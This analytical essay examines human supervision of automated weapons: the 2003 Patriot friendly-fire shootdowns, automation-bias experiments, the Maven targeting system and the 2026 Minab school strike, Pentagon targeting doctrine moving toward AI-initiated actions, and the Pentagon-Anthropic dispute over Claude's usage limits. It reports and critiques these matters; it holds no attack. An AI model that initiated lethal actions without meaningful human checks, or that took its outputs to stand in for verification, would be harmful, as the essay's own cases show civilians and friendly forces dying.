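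The August remark suggests that at least one weapon had entered the review by then, though it could also mean that the new working group had started sorting candidates. Some secrecy is reasonable, since an enemy would want to know about the targets and countermeasures that reviewers examine. But a yearly count of approvals, refusals and waivers seems unlikely to help an enemy, and the Pentagon had been willing to give the count when it was zero. According to the Congressional Research Service, senior officials had still not publicly confirmed by March 2026 whether the United States had or was developing lethal autonomous weapons.

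## The Patriot shootdowns of 2003: when supervision failed

Patriot is the US Army's main system for shooting down aircraft and missiles. A battery has a radar, several launchers and a control van, where two soldiers watch the symbols the computer assigns to whatever the radar tracks. In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only when an operator authorizes it. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it, which makes it an operator-supervised autonomous weapon under the directive's later definitions. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries with soldiers at the controls shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen. An American pilot also fired on a Patriot battery.

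Engineers had adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system designed to intercept nuclear missiles at the edge of space. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on Patriot from the late 1970s, writes in his memoir of the program, *Patriot Wars* (2017), that the Army at first told crews not to use this mode because the software handled ambiguous cases badly, and such cases are common at lower altitudes. In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraqi Scud missiles came in too fast for operators to manage each step, so crews switched it on. Soldiers then had no role in the decision to fire, according to the Department of Defense's *False Alarms and False Targets*. Patriots also reacted to missiles that did not exist, and units later changed to a manual mode. The Army still came out of the war confident in the automatic mode, and a 1992 paper by Hawley warning against relying on it had no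 effect.

### Three incidents in eleven days

Shortly before three in the morning on March 23, 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending toward its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew nearby was watching for ballistic missiles. *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the Ministry of Defence's summary of the British inquiry, reports that a symbol on the crew's screen indicated an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, coming directly at them. The battery sent an electronic "identification friend or foe" (IFF) challenge and got no reply. The crew launched, and the missile killed the Tornado's pilot and navigator instantly.

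The British board says the crew had about one minute to decide. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, says they had less than ten seconds. The two times may be measured from different moments, but the board's figure is probably more reliable because it had witness statements.

The crew could do little in that minute to check what the target was. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach battalion headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighboring battery and could not see the wider air picture. They also lacked the codes for a simpler IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used. The Tornado's encrypted IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight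 path changed. But the crew could not have known that, and waiting could have killed them if the target had been a real anti-radiation missile. According to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), US Central Command also concluded that the crew had followed the rules of engagement.

The next day a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16 about 30 miles south of Najaf. The pilot knew that a ground radar was tracking the jet, but not whose it was, and fired an anti-radiation missile that damaged the radar but hurt no one, Fox News reported. A pilot being tracked has to assume that a missile could follow at any moment. The Patriot crew's actions are less clear. StrategyPage's *Air Defense* (2003), which cites no source, says the crew had taken cover from mortar fire and left the system on automatic. If so, nobody was supervising it. Another F-16 pilot, quoted in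 Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile*, complained that Patriots "were locking us up on a regular basis".

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted another check before any launch. They left Patriot in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so they could not fire until someone returned them to ready. Hawley traces the next death to this arrangement.

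Just after midnight on April 2, Navy Lieutenant Nathan White was flying an F/A-18 over south-central Iraq after a bombing raid. *Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004) gives the fullest account of what the Patriot crews saw. It is a television investigation by a reporter who had been embedded with the unit and who relied on unnamed sources for that night. Echo Battery's screen showed a ballistic missile launched from Iraq and predicted to hit the battery. Several batteries appeared to be tracking it, as did the battalion's command post. There was no missile, and Hawley attributes the track to electromagnetic interference. The physicist Theodore Postol had offered a similar explanation in *An Informed Guess About Why Patriot Fired Upon Friendly Aircraft*, which showed how two radars of the same type tracking one object could generate a "ghost".

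Seconds before the predicted impact, the officer directing the battle from the command post ordered the launchers brought to ready. According to Hawley, the officer wanted only to prepare to fire, and either did not know or forgot that the batteries were in automatic mode. In that mode, the order launched two interceptors. Central Command found the same sequence of events, according to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, but also found that the command center had to launch quickly. An operator could have opened a display showing whether the object was flying at the speed of a missile or an aircraft, but the interceptors launched before anyone checked. One found no ballistic missile, homed in on White's jet and killed him.

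About 100 miles to the south, Alpha Battery's screens then showed White's flight leader as a ballistic missile. The battery's officers had orders to launch, but they were farther back and had more time, so they examined the flight data and held fire. The next day Echo's screen showed fifteen ballistic missiles at once. The battery had lost contact with the command post and had authority to shoot, but its officers no longer trusted the system and did not fire.

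### What the inquiries found

The British board named eight contributory factors in the loss of the Tornado, most of which were in place before the Patriot crew saw the symbol. For example, the computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were broad enough to cover the many types available worldwide, and a Tornado descending to land met them. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have. It also faulted the return route, which planners had drawn without regard to where the Patriots were.

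A task force of the US Defense Science Board (2005) called Patriot's missile defense a substantial success. The batteries had engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. Eight of the engagements succeeded, and the ninth probably did. The task force blamed the friendly-fire incidents on three shortfalls. The encrypted identification friend or foe (IFF) system performed very poorly, as many exercises had already shown. Air-defense systems shared so little data that a battery could be "very much alone". And the Army had given Patriot a largely automatic operating procedure and trained its operators to trust the software, which suits a heavy missile attack but not conditions when many friendly aircraft are overhead.

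Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during those thirty days, more than 4,000 for every missile Patriot engaged. As an illustration, if the software had mistaken even one sortie in 5,000 for a missile, it would have produced about eight false missiles alongside the nine real ones, and a missile symbol on a crew's screen would have been only slightly more likely to be real than false. The actual problem was worse, since Riggs reports hundreds of false missile tracks. A Patriot unit in Jordan had seen them before the invasion, but an internal Army report said that nobody told units in Kuwait.

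Hawley's own investigation began in 2004, when the general in charge of the Army's air-defense center asked how to keep operators vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley found that two of the US batteries' eleven engagements, or 18%, were against friendly aircraft. Operational tests had already shown that the software misclassified aircraft, but the warnings did not reach the training courses. The Army taught crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system without question. It also put inexperienced people in key positions and trained them through what its own board of inquiry called "rote drills". According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), twelve years of concentrating on ballistic missiles had also eroded the officers' skill at tracking aircraft.

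The Army's board recommended a reprimand for the officer who had ordered the launchers to ready, because there was enough evidence to abort the interceptors in flight. Hawley thought this was hindsight, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. He has a point, but the reprimand was for failing to stop the engagement, which is what a supervisor is there to do when the system is in automatic mode. If the Army's training left people unable to do that, they were not effectively supervising the system.

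Hawley reaches roughly the same conclusion. He writes that for about twenty years American rules had required "positive human control" of such systems without clearly defining it, and that officials thought little more than "a warm body" at the console was enough to meet the requirement. A supervised weapon with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated. He considers the old requirement similar to the Pentagon's later policy on autonomy, Directive 3000.09, although the directive also has rules on interfaces and training.

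After the shootdowns, the Army added oversight of firing decisions, put incidents like those of 2003 into training and taught operators to query the system's classifications. But when it tested new Patriot software in 2006, conditions like those behind the shootdowns were still "all-too-frequent". Hawley wrote in 2017 that such errors continued in later tests, especially when events departed from the script, and that training was not much longer than before.

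### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is psychologists' term for relying too much on a machine's output. It can lead people to act on wrong advice (an error of commission) or fail to act because the machine gave no alert (an error of omission). The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, is rejecting a machine's advice despite good evidence for it. Good automation can make automation bias worse. In a 2016 review, David Lyell and Enrico Coiera found that people made more automation bias errors with aids that were constantly accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied.

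*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment in a security setting, with 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to identify aircraft as friendly or enemy. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds in which they had seven or ten seconds to answer and the aircraft's features were partly or fully hidden. In most rounds they then received a recommendation, which was randomly right or wrong, and could change their answer. The recommendation came from either a human analyst or an AI, described as either extensively tested or still in testing.

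People who knew the least about AI changed their answers about 20% of the time after AI advice. The rate was 25% among people with some background and 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. People who got every practice round right switched 18% of the time after AI advice, compared with more than 25% of the time for those who got none right.

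These figures are weaker evidence of automation bias than they may seem. They include switches made after good advice as well as bad, so they measure reliance in general. Participants averaged only 2.65 correct answers out of five in practice, little better than chance, and people who are guessing have a good reason to take advice. Few respondents scored near the top of the AI scale, so the fall to 16% is based on a small group.

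In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to 236 future officers at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. They compared these cadets with 702 members of the public from the earlier survey who were 25 or under and had some university education. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer against a guide, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%. Cadets rejected correct advice in 44% of trials and the public in 45%. The researchers also estimated that, in rounds where the advice was wrong, cadets would follow it 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%, after adjusting for practice scores, knowledge of AI, age and sex.

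The figures for rejecting correct advice deserve little weight. Kahn and colleagues say they analyzed trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. With random advice on a two-way choice, that should happen about half the time, leaving about 260 trials for the cadets. But Kahn and colleagues report 516, which is close to the total number of easier rounds with AI advice. Many of the people counted as "rejecting" correct advice had therefore probably agreed with it from the start.

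The difference in following bad advice looks more reliable, but the experiment can't establish its cause. Cadets scored 77% in practice, compared with 52% for the public, took the survey three years later, and were volunteers from a single academy. The more telling result is that cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the source was well tested as when it was not, while the matched civilians changed theirs about as often in either case. Hawley wanted Patriot crews to learn to adjust their trust to the evidence in this way.

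Neither experiment reproduced the conditions in a Patriot van. Participants were not under fire, and they knew that a question was coming and that advice would follow. Their task was closer to approving targets from a list, as American staffs did in the 2026 war with Iran, than to watching a screen all night. Neither experiment could measure errors of omission.

### Would more human control have helped?

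The Defense Science Board recommended "more operator involvement and control". The best evidence for this is Alpha Battery, whose officers looked at the data, disregarded an order to launch and probably saved a pilot. In the Tornado case, however, a crew had already decided to fire. The F-16 pilot had also decided to fire, with no Patriot software involved in the choice. Making people decide more often would not by itself have changed either outcome.

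People also shoot the wrong targets without a computer's recommendation. On March 25, 2003, two days after the Tornado was lost, a British Challenger 2 tank fired on another outside Basra, killing two soldiers and wounding two, according to the *Select Committee on Public Accounts Twenty-First Report*. According to Kahn and colleagues, the USS Vincennes's Aegis system correctly identified an Iranian airliner as civilian in 1988, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that output and shot the aircraft down. Hawley lists the same disaster among the warnings about supervising automation that Patriot's developers missed. The two accounts are compatible, because a crew that doesn't understand when its system is reliable can err by trusting it or by overruling it.

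A similar error occurred in December 2024, when the USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18 that had been misidentified as an anti-ship missile, according to *Five minutes of chaos*, Air Force Times' report on the Navy's investigation.

In *We Shot the Wrong People* (2026), former Ranger platoon leader Ray Ramos describes a firefight in Afghanistan in August 2009. It had lasted twenty hours and caused several casualties when radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in. Snipers reported movement through their scopes, a machine-gun team confirmed it, and Ramos authorized them to fire. They hit the wrong location and wounded two Rangers. Ramos thinks AI that combined the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have prevented the mistake, but he would not let it make the decision. In ground combat, a child crouching by a road could be playing, hiding or planting a bomb, and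 Ramos argues that software matching patterns in pixels cannot judge which. Autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there is less clutter.

The argument about context is good for infantry fighting. But Ramos's case shows only that three human sources can agree and all be wrong, which doesn't establish that a person would do better than a machine. And the Patriot shootdowns happened in the sky, which Ramos considers an easier environment for machines.

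Adding a human decision can also disable a weapon. After White's death, the Air Force took away the batteries' authority to fire, even in self-defense, and required its own approval for every shot. Hawley points out that a ballistic missile often arrives before approval can be given, so the rule effectively removed Patriot from combat. Luckily, no more missiles came. In a mass attack, operators who insist on examining every track could let some missiles through, and Hawley accepts that such attacks require a high level of automation. Echo Battery was right to refuse to fire at fifteen tracks because all of them were apparently false, but refusing would have been a disaster if one had been real.

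The evidence better supports the view that supervision is worth little unless the supervisor has time, information and training. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had perhaps a minute but almost no independent information. Echo's operators could have seen the speed data by pressing one button, but they had no time to look. Alpha had both time and information, although this comparison rests on one night and on Riggs's unnamed sources. Training determines whether people think to check at all. Hawley wants operators to accept that the system is fallible, learn from experience when to trust it, and practice on difficult cases instead of drills. He also wants developers to test how people and machines work together while there is still time to change the design.

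Even that may not be enough. Hawley came to doubt that anyone can say what "adequately trained" means for this job, because people are bad at staying alert for hours while nothing happens and then taking over in seconds. Several of the most promising fixes for Patriot therefore involved decisions made well before an engagement, such as tighter classification criteria, working IFF codes and safe corridors for returning aircraft. Such decisions fit the Pentagon's broad idea of human judgment, but they work only if someone makes them for the war at hand. In 2003 the Army had instead loaded its batteries with generic criteria for missiles from all over the world.

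## AI-assisted targeting and the 2026 targeting doctrine

The staffs who planned American strikes in the 2026 war with Iran had an easier task in some ways than a Patriot crew in 2003, which had about a minute to judge a symbol on a screen. The staffs could prepare many targets before the war began, and they used targeting support systems, which are software that finds, ranks or recommends targets for people to approve or refuse but does not itself fire.

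The US military's main AI-assisted targeting system is the Maven Smart System, which the data company Palantir builds for the Pentagon. On February 28, the first day of the war with Iran, American missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, Iran. The military's target database still listed the school as a naval facility.

### How Maven turns data into targets

Maven began as a way to search drone video. Its algorithms picked out people and vehicles in the footage, and the Pentagon first used them in Iraq, Syria and Somalia in December 2017, according to *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi's (2026) investigation for the monitoring group Airwars. Google, the first technology partner, left in 2018 after protests over the work. Palantir replaced it and supplied a single display that combines many sources.

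*Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) describes the functions of such systems. For example, if a drone films a truck carrying rockets, a vision algorithm marks the truck in the video. The software links that sighting to anything else known about the same spot, such as a radar track, an intercepted radio call or last month's satellite image. It then suggests how urgent the target is and which units could hit it. A person checks the entry and approves it. Maven can then send the target and the fire order straight to the computers that control Army artillery, so nobody has to retype the coordinates.

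A building can reach the list even if no sensor has picked it out. The military keeps a database of foreign installations, and Maven takes in those records along with its other data. If the database lists a building as a naval facility, the software starts from that classification.

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco report that 20 people in the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used Maven in 2022 for targeting work that had taken 2,000 people during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. By early 2026, every US combatant command had licenses for Maven. Targeting without Maven is not always a careful human process. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco also found that staffs in recent air campaigns had compiled most of the joint target list in spreadsheets and slides, which were almost impossible to keep up to date.

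Even when targeting software correctly detects a vehicle, a person still has to judge who is in it. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven correctly detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The strike killed two men, and a third, named Barakat, lost his right arm. Barakat said they were farm laborers driving home from an olive press. The US military rejected the claim and never released the results of a second review.

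Shabibi also examined the early use of Maven in Somalia and found no evidence that it reduced civilian harm. The piece's title links Maven's introduction to increased harm, a stronger claim that is hard to establish because the number of strikes that used the algorithms remains classified.

### Why the directive does not cover it

Maven is a separate program that sends proposed targets to a staff, so it is probably not a weapon system and falls outside Directive 3000.09. A Tomahawk missile that flies to coordinates a person has approved is an ordinary guided weapon. The directive's rules on testing, displays and training therefore apply to the missile, but not to the software used to propose its target.

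CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande, argues that lethal decisions are increasingly made in the software that commands a weapon. It calls for widening the directive's definition to cover any software agent that can select and engage targets without further human intervention. That change would matter for future systems, but it probably wouldn't have covered Maven in Iran, because Maven required a person's approval. A rule covering Maven would have to resemble the directive's requirements for semi-autonomous weapons, which apply even though an operator selects every target.

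### The figures from the war with Iran

The most repeated figure is that US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) credits this figure to The Washington Post and reports that Maven generated hundreds of strike coordinates in the same period. Neither number shows how many of those targets began as Maven recommendations.

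US Central Command (Centcom), which ran the campaign, put the total at 5,500 by March 11, according to a Washington Post report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). That is about 460 a day over twelve days, so the pace of the first day did not last. In mid-April Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026) put the total at more than 13,000. Airwars found that far more sites were targeted in the first days than in any recent American or Israeli campaign, according to The Intercept (2026).

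Another figure, 5,000 targets a day, measures Maven's capacity, not the number of strikes. In GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026), Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book on Maven, says the system could process about 1,000 targets a day before it included large language models and 5,000 afterwards.

Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Centcom, said on March 11 that AI tools reduce processes that took hours, and sometimes days, to seconds. NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* reports that officials told Bloomberg that Maven cut hours of work to minutes. Both accounts describe how quickly the process runs with the software, but they don't include how long a person spent on a target before approving it.

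The commercial language model was Anthropic's Claude. The Washington Post reported that Claude powers the American version of Maven in part. Military Times says, without giving a source, that Claude ranks targets by strategic importance and drafts a legal justification for each strike. If that is right, the drafting may matter more than the ranking, because a lawyer who starts from a finished justification, based on the same intelligence file used to select the target, has to look outside that file to discover that it is wrong.

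### The school at Minab

The Shajareh Tayyebeh school stood less than 100 yards from a naval installation of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, on land that was once part of the compound. Satellite images show that a wall separated the two by about 2016. An image from 2018 shows a football pitch and brightly painted walls.

Sources differ on how many people the strike killed, though they agree that most were children. In early April the prosecutor in Minab gave a final toll of 156. *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) lists the dead as 120 students, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a clinic technician and a teacher's unborn child. A United Nations fact-finding mission reported 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to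 hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* gives Bloomberg's October count of more than 150 dead, at least 123 of them children.

Some earlier totals were higher. In March, UN and Iranian officials cited at least 168 deaths. Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026) gave about 180 in May, and a Bloomberg story in June gave nearly 200. The prosecutor's figure seems the best available because its categories add up and the UN mission's total differs from it by at most one, although the mission may have used the same records.

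*U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike*, which the Los Angeles Times carried in June 2026, reports that an intelligence analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 and noted them in a digital tool. The tool was not linked to the official targeting database, a 1980s system that often depends on manual updates. Analysts reviewed the same building several more times over the following years, but nobody corrected the database entry.

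A Pentagon inquiry has connected the strike to AI, but only according to anonymous officials, who told Bloomberg that flawed intelligence, outdated imagery and over-reliance on AI had all contributed. In NDTV's account of that reporting, the misclassified site was entered into Maven with other potential targets and was among those the system recommended for the first day. Some Centcom personnel had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, though it is unclear why. Palantir responded that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting deficiencies in it, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

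AI output was apparently part of the process that led to the strike. As The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* points out, the reporting does not establish that an AI system decided by itself to attack a school. Nor does it establish that Maven misidentified the building. People had left a false entry in the database, and the software passed it on as a recommendation. According to Military Times, former military officials told Semafor that humans, not AI, were to blame. That is fair with regard to the database, but if staff skipped checks because they thought the software was doing them, that was automation bias, and the software was part of the cause.

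Haste and staff cuts also contributed. Officials told Bloomberg that the order for an overwhelming assault left less time to finalize targets. CNN's sources said that senior commanders, rushing to provide targets, had ignored warnings for the sake of "expediency". Centcom's civilian-harm team had shrunk from ten people to one. No specialist in civilian harm looked at the Minab site beforehand, and no rule required it. Laurie Blank, a former special counsel at the Pentagon, told Bloomberg that rushing to hit pre-planned targets is different from responding under attack, especially in an operation launched by choice. The argument for automating targeting to save time hardly applies to a building that had been on file for years.

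The UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. It said the United States had "failed in its obligation to do everything feasible to verify" the target. That obligation applies whether or not the military uses Maven to identify a target.

The US government has not publicly accepted responsibility. Cooper told Congress in May that the school sat on an active cruise missile site, according to The Yeshiva World's *CENTCOM Chief*. President Trump said in July that he didn't think anybody would ever be able to say what happened. But an official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school site had been struck. In October, Bloomberg's sources said that the inquiry had been nearly complete for months and that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's advisers planned to hold the report until at least after the November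 elections.

### The doctrine approved in April 2026

During that inquiry, the Pentagon approved a new edition of its joint targeting doctrine without announcing it. Bloomberg News reviewed the document and reported on it in June. The text is unclassified, but the Pentagon does not release it, and the latest public edition is from 2018.

The new edition's chapter on the future of targeting describes current practice as "'human in the loop' systems, in which a human initiates actions". It envisions a move to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". In the older terms, the person would move from "in the loop" to "on the loop". The chapter adds that the speed of future warfare and the progress of adversaries "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

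The size of this shift depends on what counts as an action. If AI sends a drone back for a second look at a suspicious truck, it has initiated an action, and few people would object. If AI starts an attack while an officer watches, it resembles a Patriot battery in automatic mode, but with a much wider range of targets. The passages Bloomberg quotes fit either reading. Bloomberg calls the document the most explicit sign so far of a Pentagon focus on removing humans from life-and-death decisions. That is a strong interpretation, since the sentence uses the word "may", but "completely autonomous" is hard to read narrowly.

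Doctrine also cannot be used to approve a weapon, so a completely autonomous lethal system would still need senior review under Directive 3000.09 unless it had an exemption or a waiver. But the White House ordered an update of that directive in the same month that Bloomberg published its report.

The 2026 targeting doctrine also warns that relying exclusively on AI "poses serious moral and legal dilemmas" and requires unambiguous ethical guidelines, but the document does not supply them. It says the military "must exercise caution to avoid over-reliance on AI output without human ..." because algorithms can take in intelligence at a scale and speed far beyond human capacity. An appendix adds that "automation is not a replacement for human thinking or proactive communications". Commanders remain responsible for obeying the law of war and the rules of engagement, whatever tools their staffs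 use.

They also expect AI to improve targeting, for instance by comparing data from several sources to check whether a report is true. Such a comparison might have caught the error at Minab. But target vetting, a separate check on the intelligence behind each target, is an "optional process" in the doctrine, according to the Los Angeles Times. A former senior intelligence official told Bloomberg that skipping it for the opening day of a campaign would be "unthinkable". Centcom did vet targets before the war, so it had not dropped the step altogether.

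The Air Force approved its own revised targeting manual on May 1. The list of changes in the U.S. Air Force's *Doctrine Quarterly* (2026) includes updates from the joint publication and new requirements on civilian harm, but does not mention AI.

When Bloomberg asked about the joint doctrine, a Pentagon official replied that the department "ensures that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that its AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets". This does not strictly contradict the disputed chapter, which describes a possible future, because the official was describing current practice. But the official did not promise that this practice would continue. The official also left "critical" undefined, so whoever classifies a decision as routine can remove the human from it without breaking the pledge. The second claim is true only because it is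 limited to AI, since Phalanx can already select and fire at missiles by itself.

### Seconds per target

A rough calculation shows what being in the loop could mean at these rates. If *N* people each review targets for *h* hours a day, and *R* targets arrive per day, the average time for each target in seconds is

3,600 × *N* × *h* ÷ *R*

The table is an illustration that assumes 12-hour shifts without breaks and one review per target. It does not show how Centcom staffed the war. The team of 20 matches the size of the XVIII Airborne Corps group, whose members did all the targeting work, including approvals.

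| Targets per day | One approving officer | 20 reviewers sharing the list |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 (the first day's strikes) | 43 seconds | 14 minutes |
| 5,000 (Maven's capacity, according to Manson) | 9 seconds | 3 minutes |

The first row probably understates the review time for Iran, where planners had prepared targets in advance. If they had spread the reviews over ten days, a single officer would have had about seven minutes for each target and the team of 20 more than two hours. But if two people, such as an analyst and a lawyer, must check every target, the team's time per check falls by half.

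A reviewer can read a label and press a button in nine seconds, and might be able to read a summary and glance at a picture in forty-three. Neither is enough time to call an analyst or order a new image, so approval would amount to confirming that the entry looks complete, as the entry for Minab presumably did. Such approval comes close to the reflexive button-pressing that American officials described in their 2018 paper. Fecteau, an Army officer who works with AI, sees a similar risk of reviewers in the Iran war increasingly validating a model's logic instead of challenging it independently.

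More time would help only if reviewers used it to look beyond the file. Fourteen minutes is enough to find a commercial satellite image showing a football pitch. But analysts had years to correct the school's entry and had reviewed the building repeatedly.

The military responds that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot", as Cooper put it in the March 11 message. The Pentagon says AI gives commanders the most current and accurate picture possible while they stay in charge of every decision. David Petraeus, a retired general and former head of Centcom, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision at Minab.

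All of this establishes who decides, but not how much that person knew. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco make the better defense of the software when they argue that it takes over tedious work and frees people to exercise judgment. They also list ways this can fail, including pressure to shorten complex judgments and less time for cross-checking. Commanders can use the hours Maven saves to examine each target more closely or to strike more targets, but the published figures for the first day describe only the second use.

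Centcom has since changed its procedures. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which summarizes a Bloomberg report from September, describes dozens of changes to Maven. The software can now re-examine the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts tell whether a building is in civilian use. Centcom has also added more open-source information and strengthened its reviews of planned targets before strikes. These changes are sensible, and Maven now does checks that some staff had wrongly assumed it already did. But reviewers could also come to trust an entry because Maven has not flagged it. Maven still cannot correct the authoritative database, so a false entry stays until a person changes it.

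## The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic

On February 27, 2026, the day before the war with Iran began, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that the Pentagon would stop using Claude, the language model inside Maven. Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude, had refused to let the military use the model in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon wanted a contract that allowed any lawful use.

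Neither limit was new. Judge Rita Lin, who heard one of the two resulting lawsuits, described their history in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the usage policy for the Pentagon had always ruled out both activities. The policy was otherwise looser than the one for ordinary customers. By January 2026, for example, it allowed offensive cyber operations. Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude to do and had no technical means of enforcing the policy.

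### "Any lawful use"

In fall 2025 the Pentagon was planning to put Claude on GenAI.mil, one of its AI platforms, and told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Hegseth made that demand a general rule on January 9, 2026. In a memorandum quoted in the R Street Institute's *Tech leader*, he wrote that the department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He gave officials 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services, and told them to revise existing AI guidance to match.

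Defense One (2026) took this to mean that AI need only meet the legal standard that applies to force in general. That is true of the contracts but not of the Pentagon as a whole, because Hegseth's memorandum did not repeal Directive 3000.09 or its senior review. But breaching an internal directive isn't necessarily illegal, so a supplier that had accepted "any lawful use" would probably have no contractual ground to object if the Pentagon ignored or rewrote the directive.

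Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two. From early December to early March, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, traded emails and draft clauses with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, who was asking Anthropic to lift its ban on fully autonomous weapons. Michael would also help decide whether the Pentagon could develop such a weapon, because as under secretary he has one of the three votes in the first stage of the directive's senior review.

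According to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), Anthropic reportedly asked about the military's use of Claude, and Pentagon officials worried that the company might try to restrict uses it disliked. American forces had reportedly used Claude that January in the operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Michael later told the court that an Anthropic executive, speaking to another supplier, had questioned the use of Claude in an operation. Amodei had already assured the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use.

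Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what it needs.

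### What each side argued

Amodei (2026) gave Anthropic's public answer in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*. He accepted that the military, not private companies, makes military decisions, and that fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense". But he objected that today's leading AI systems "are simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons", and that the guardrails these weapons would need don't exist yet. Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on research to make AI systems more reliable, but he said the Pentagon had not accepted.

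Amodei's objection to domestic surveillance would hold even if Claude made no mistakes. The government can legally buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could assemble them into a picture of anyone's life. Amodei thought the law had not yet adapted to that possibility, so a promise to obey the law offered little protection.

Better models could remove the objection to using Claude in autonomous weapons. But Amodei's statement contained no error rates or test results, so outsiders could not tell how far Claude fell short or what score would be good enough. The Pentagon did not argue that Claude was ready. The Congressional Research Service noted in April that the department was not publicly known to be using Claude or any similar model within autonomous weapons.

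The Pentagon argued that Anthropic was claiming authority over military decisions. In a post on X, Hegseth demanded access "for every LAWFUL purpose" and accused the company of trying "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". President Trump wrote that the decision about how the military fights belongs to the commander in chief and the leaders he appoints. In an internal memorandum of March 2, Michael objected that Anthropic's terms "would constrain the DoW beyond what is in the law" and that the company had demanded "an approval role in the operational decision chain".

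Michael based that last charge on a December meeting. He said Anthropic's leaders had told him that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to have one of its limits waived. A commander under missile attack can't wait for a company's permission, but without the option to call, the use would have been banned outright. Judge Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any restriction on operations beyond its usage policy. After the break, Amodei (2026) wrote in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that the two exceptions concerned "high-level usage areas, and not operational decision-making".

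Anthropic stated its terms before the sale, and Amodei offered several times to help the Pentagon move to a competitor. Hegseth's complaint is therefore much weaker than it would be against a supplier that switched off its product in the middle of a battle. Still, the Pentagon had a practical reason to worry, because once Claude was built into Maven and other systems, replacing it would take months, and in that time a limit that had seemed unlikely to apply could start to matter.

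### The measures against the company

At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, a little over an hour before the deadline, Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth directed the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk and announced that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Taken literally, that would have barred an aircraft manufacturer from using Claude even for payroll.

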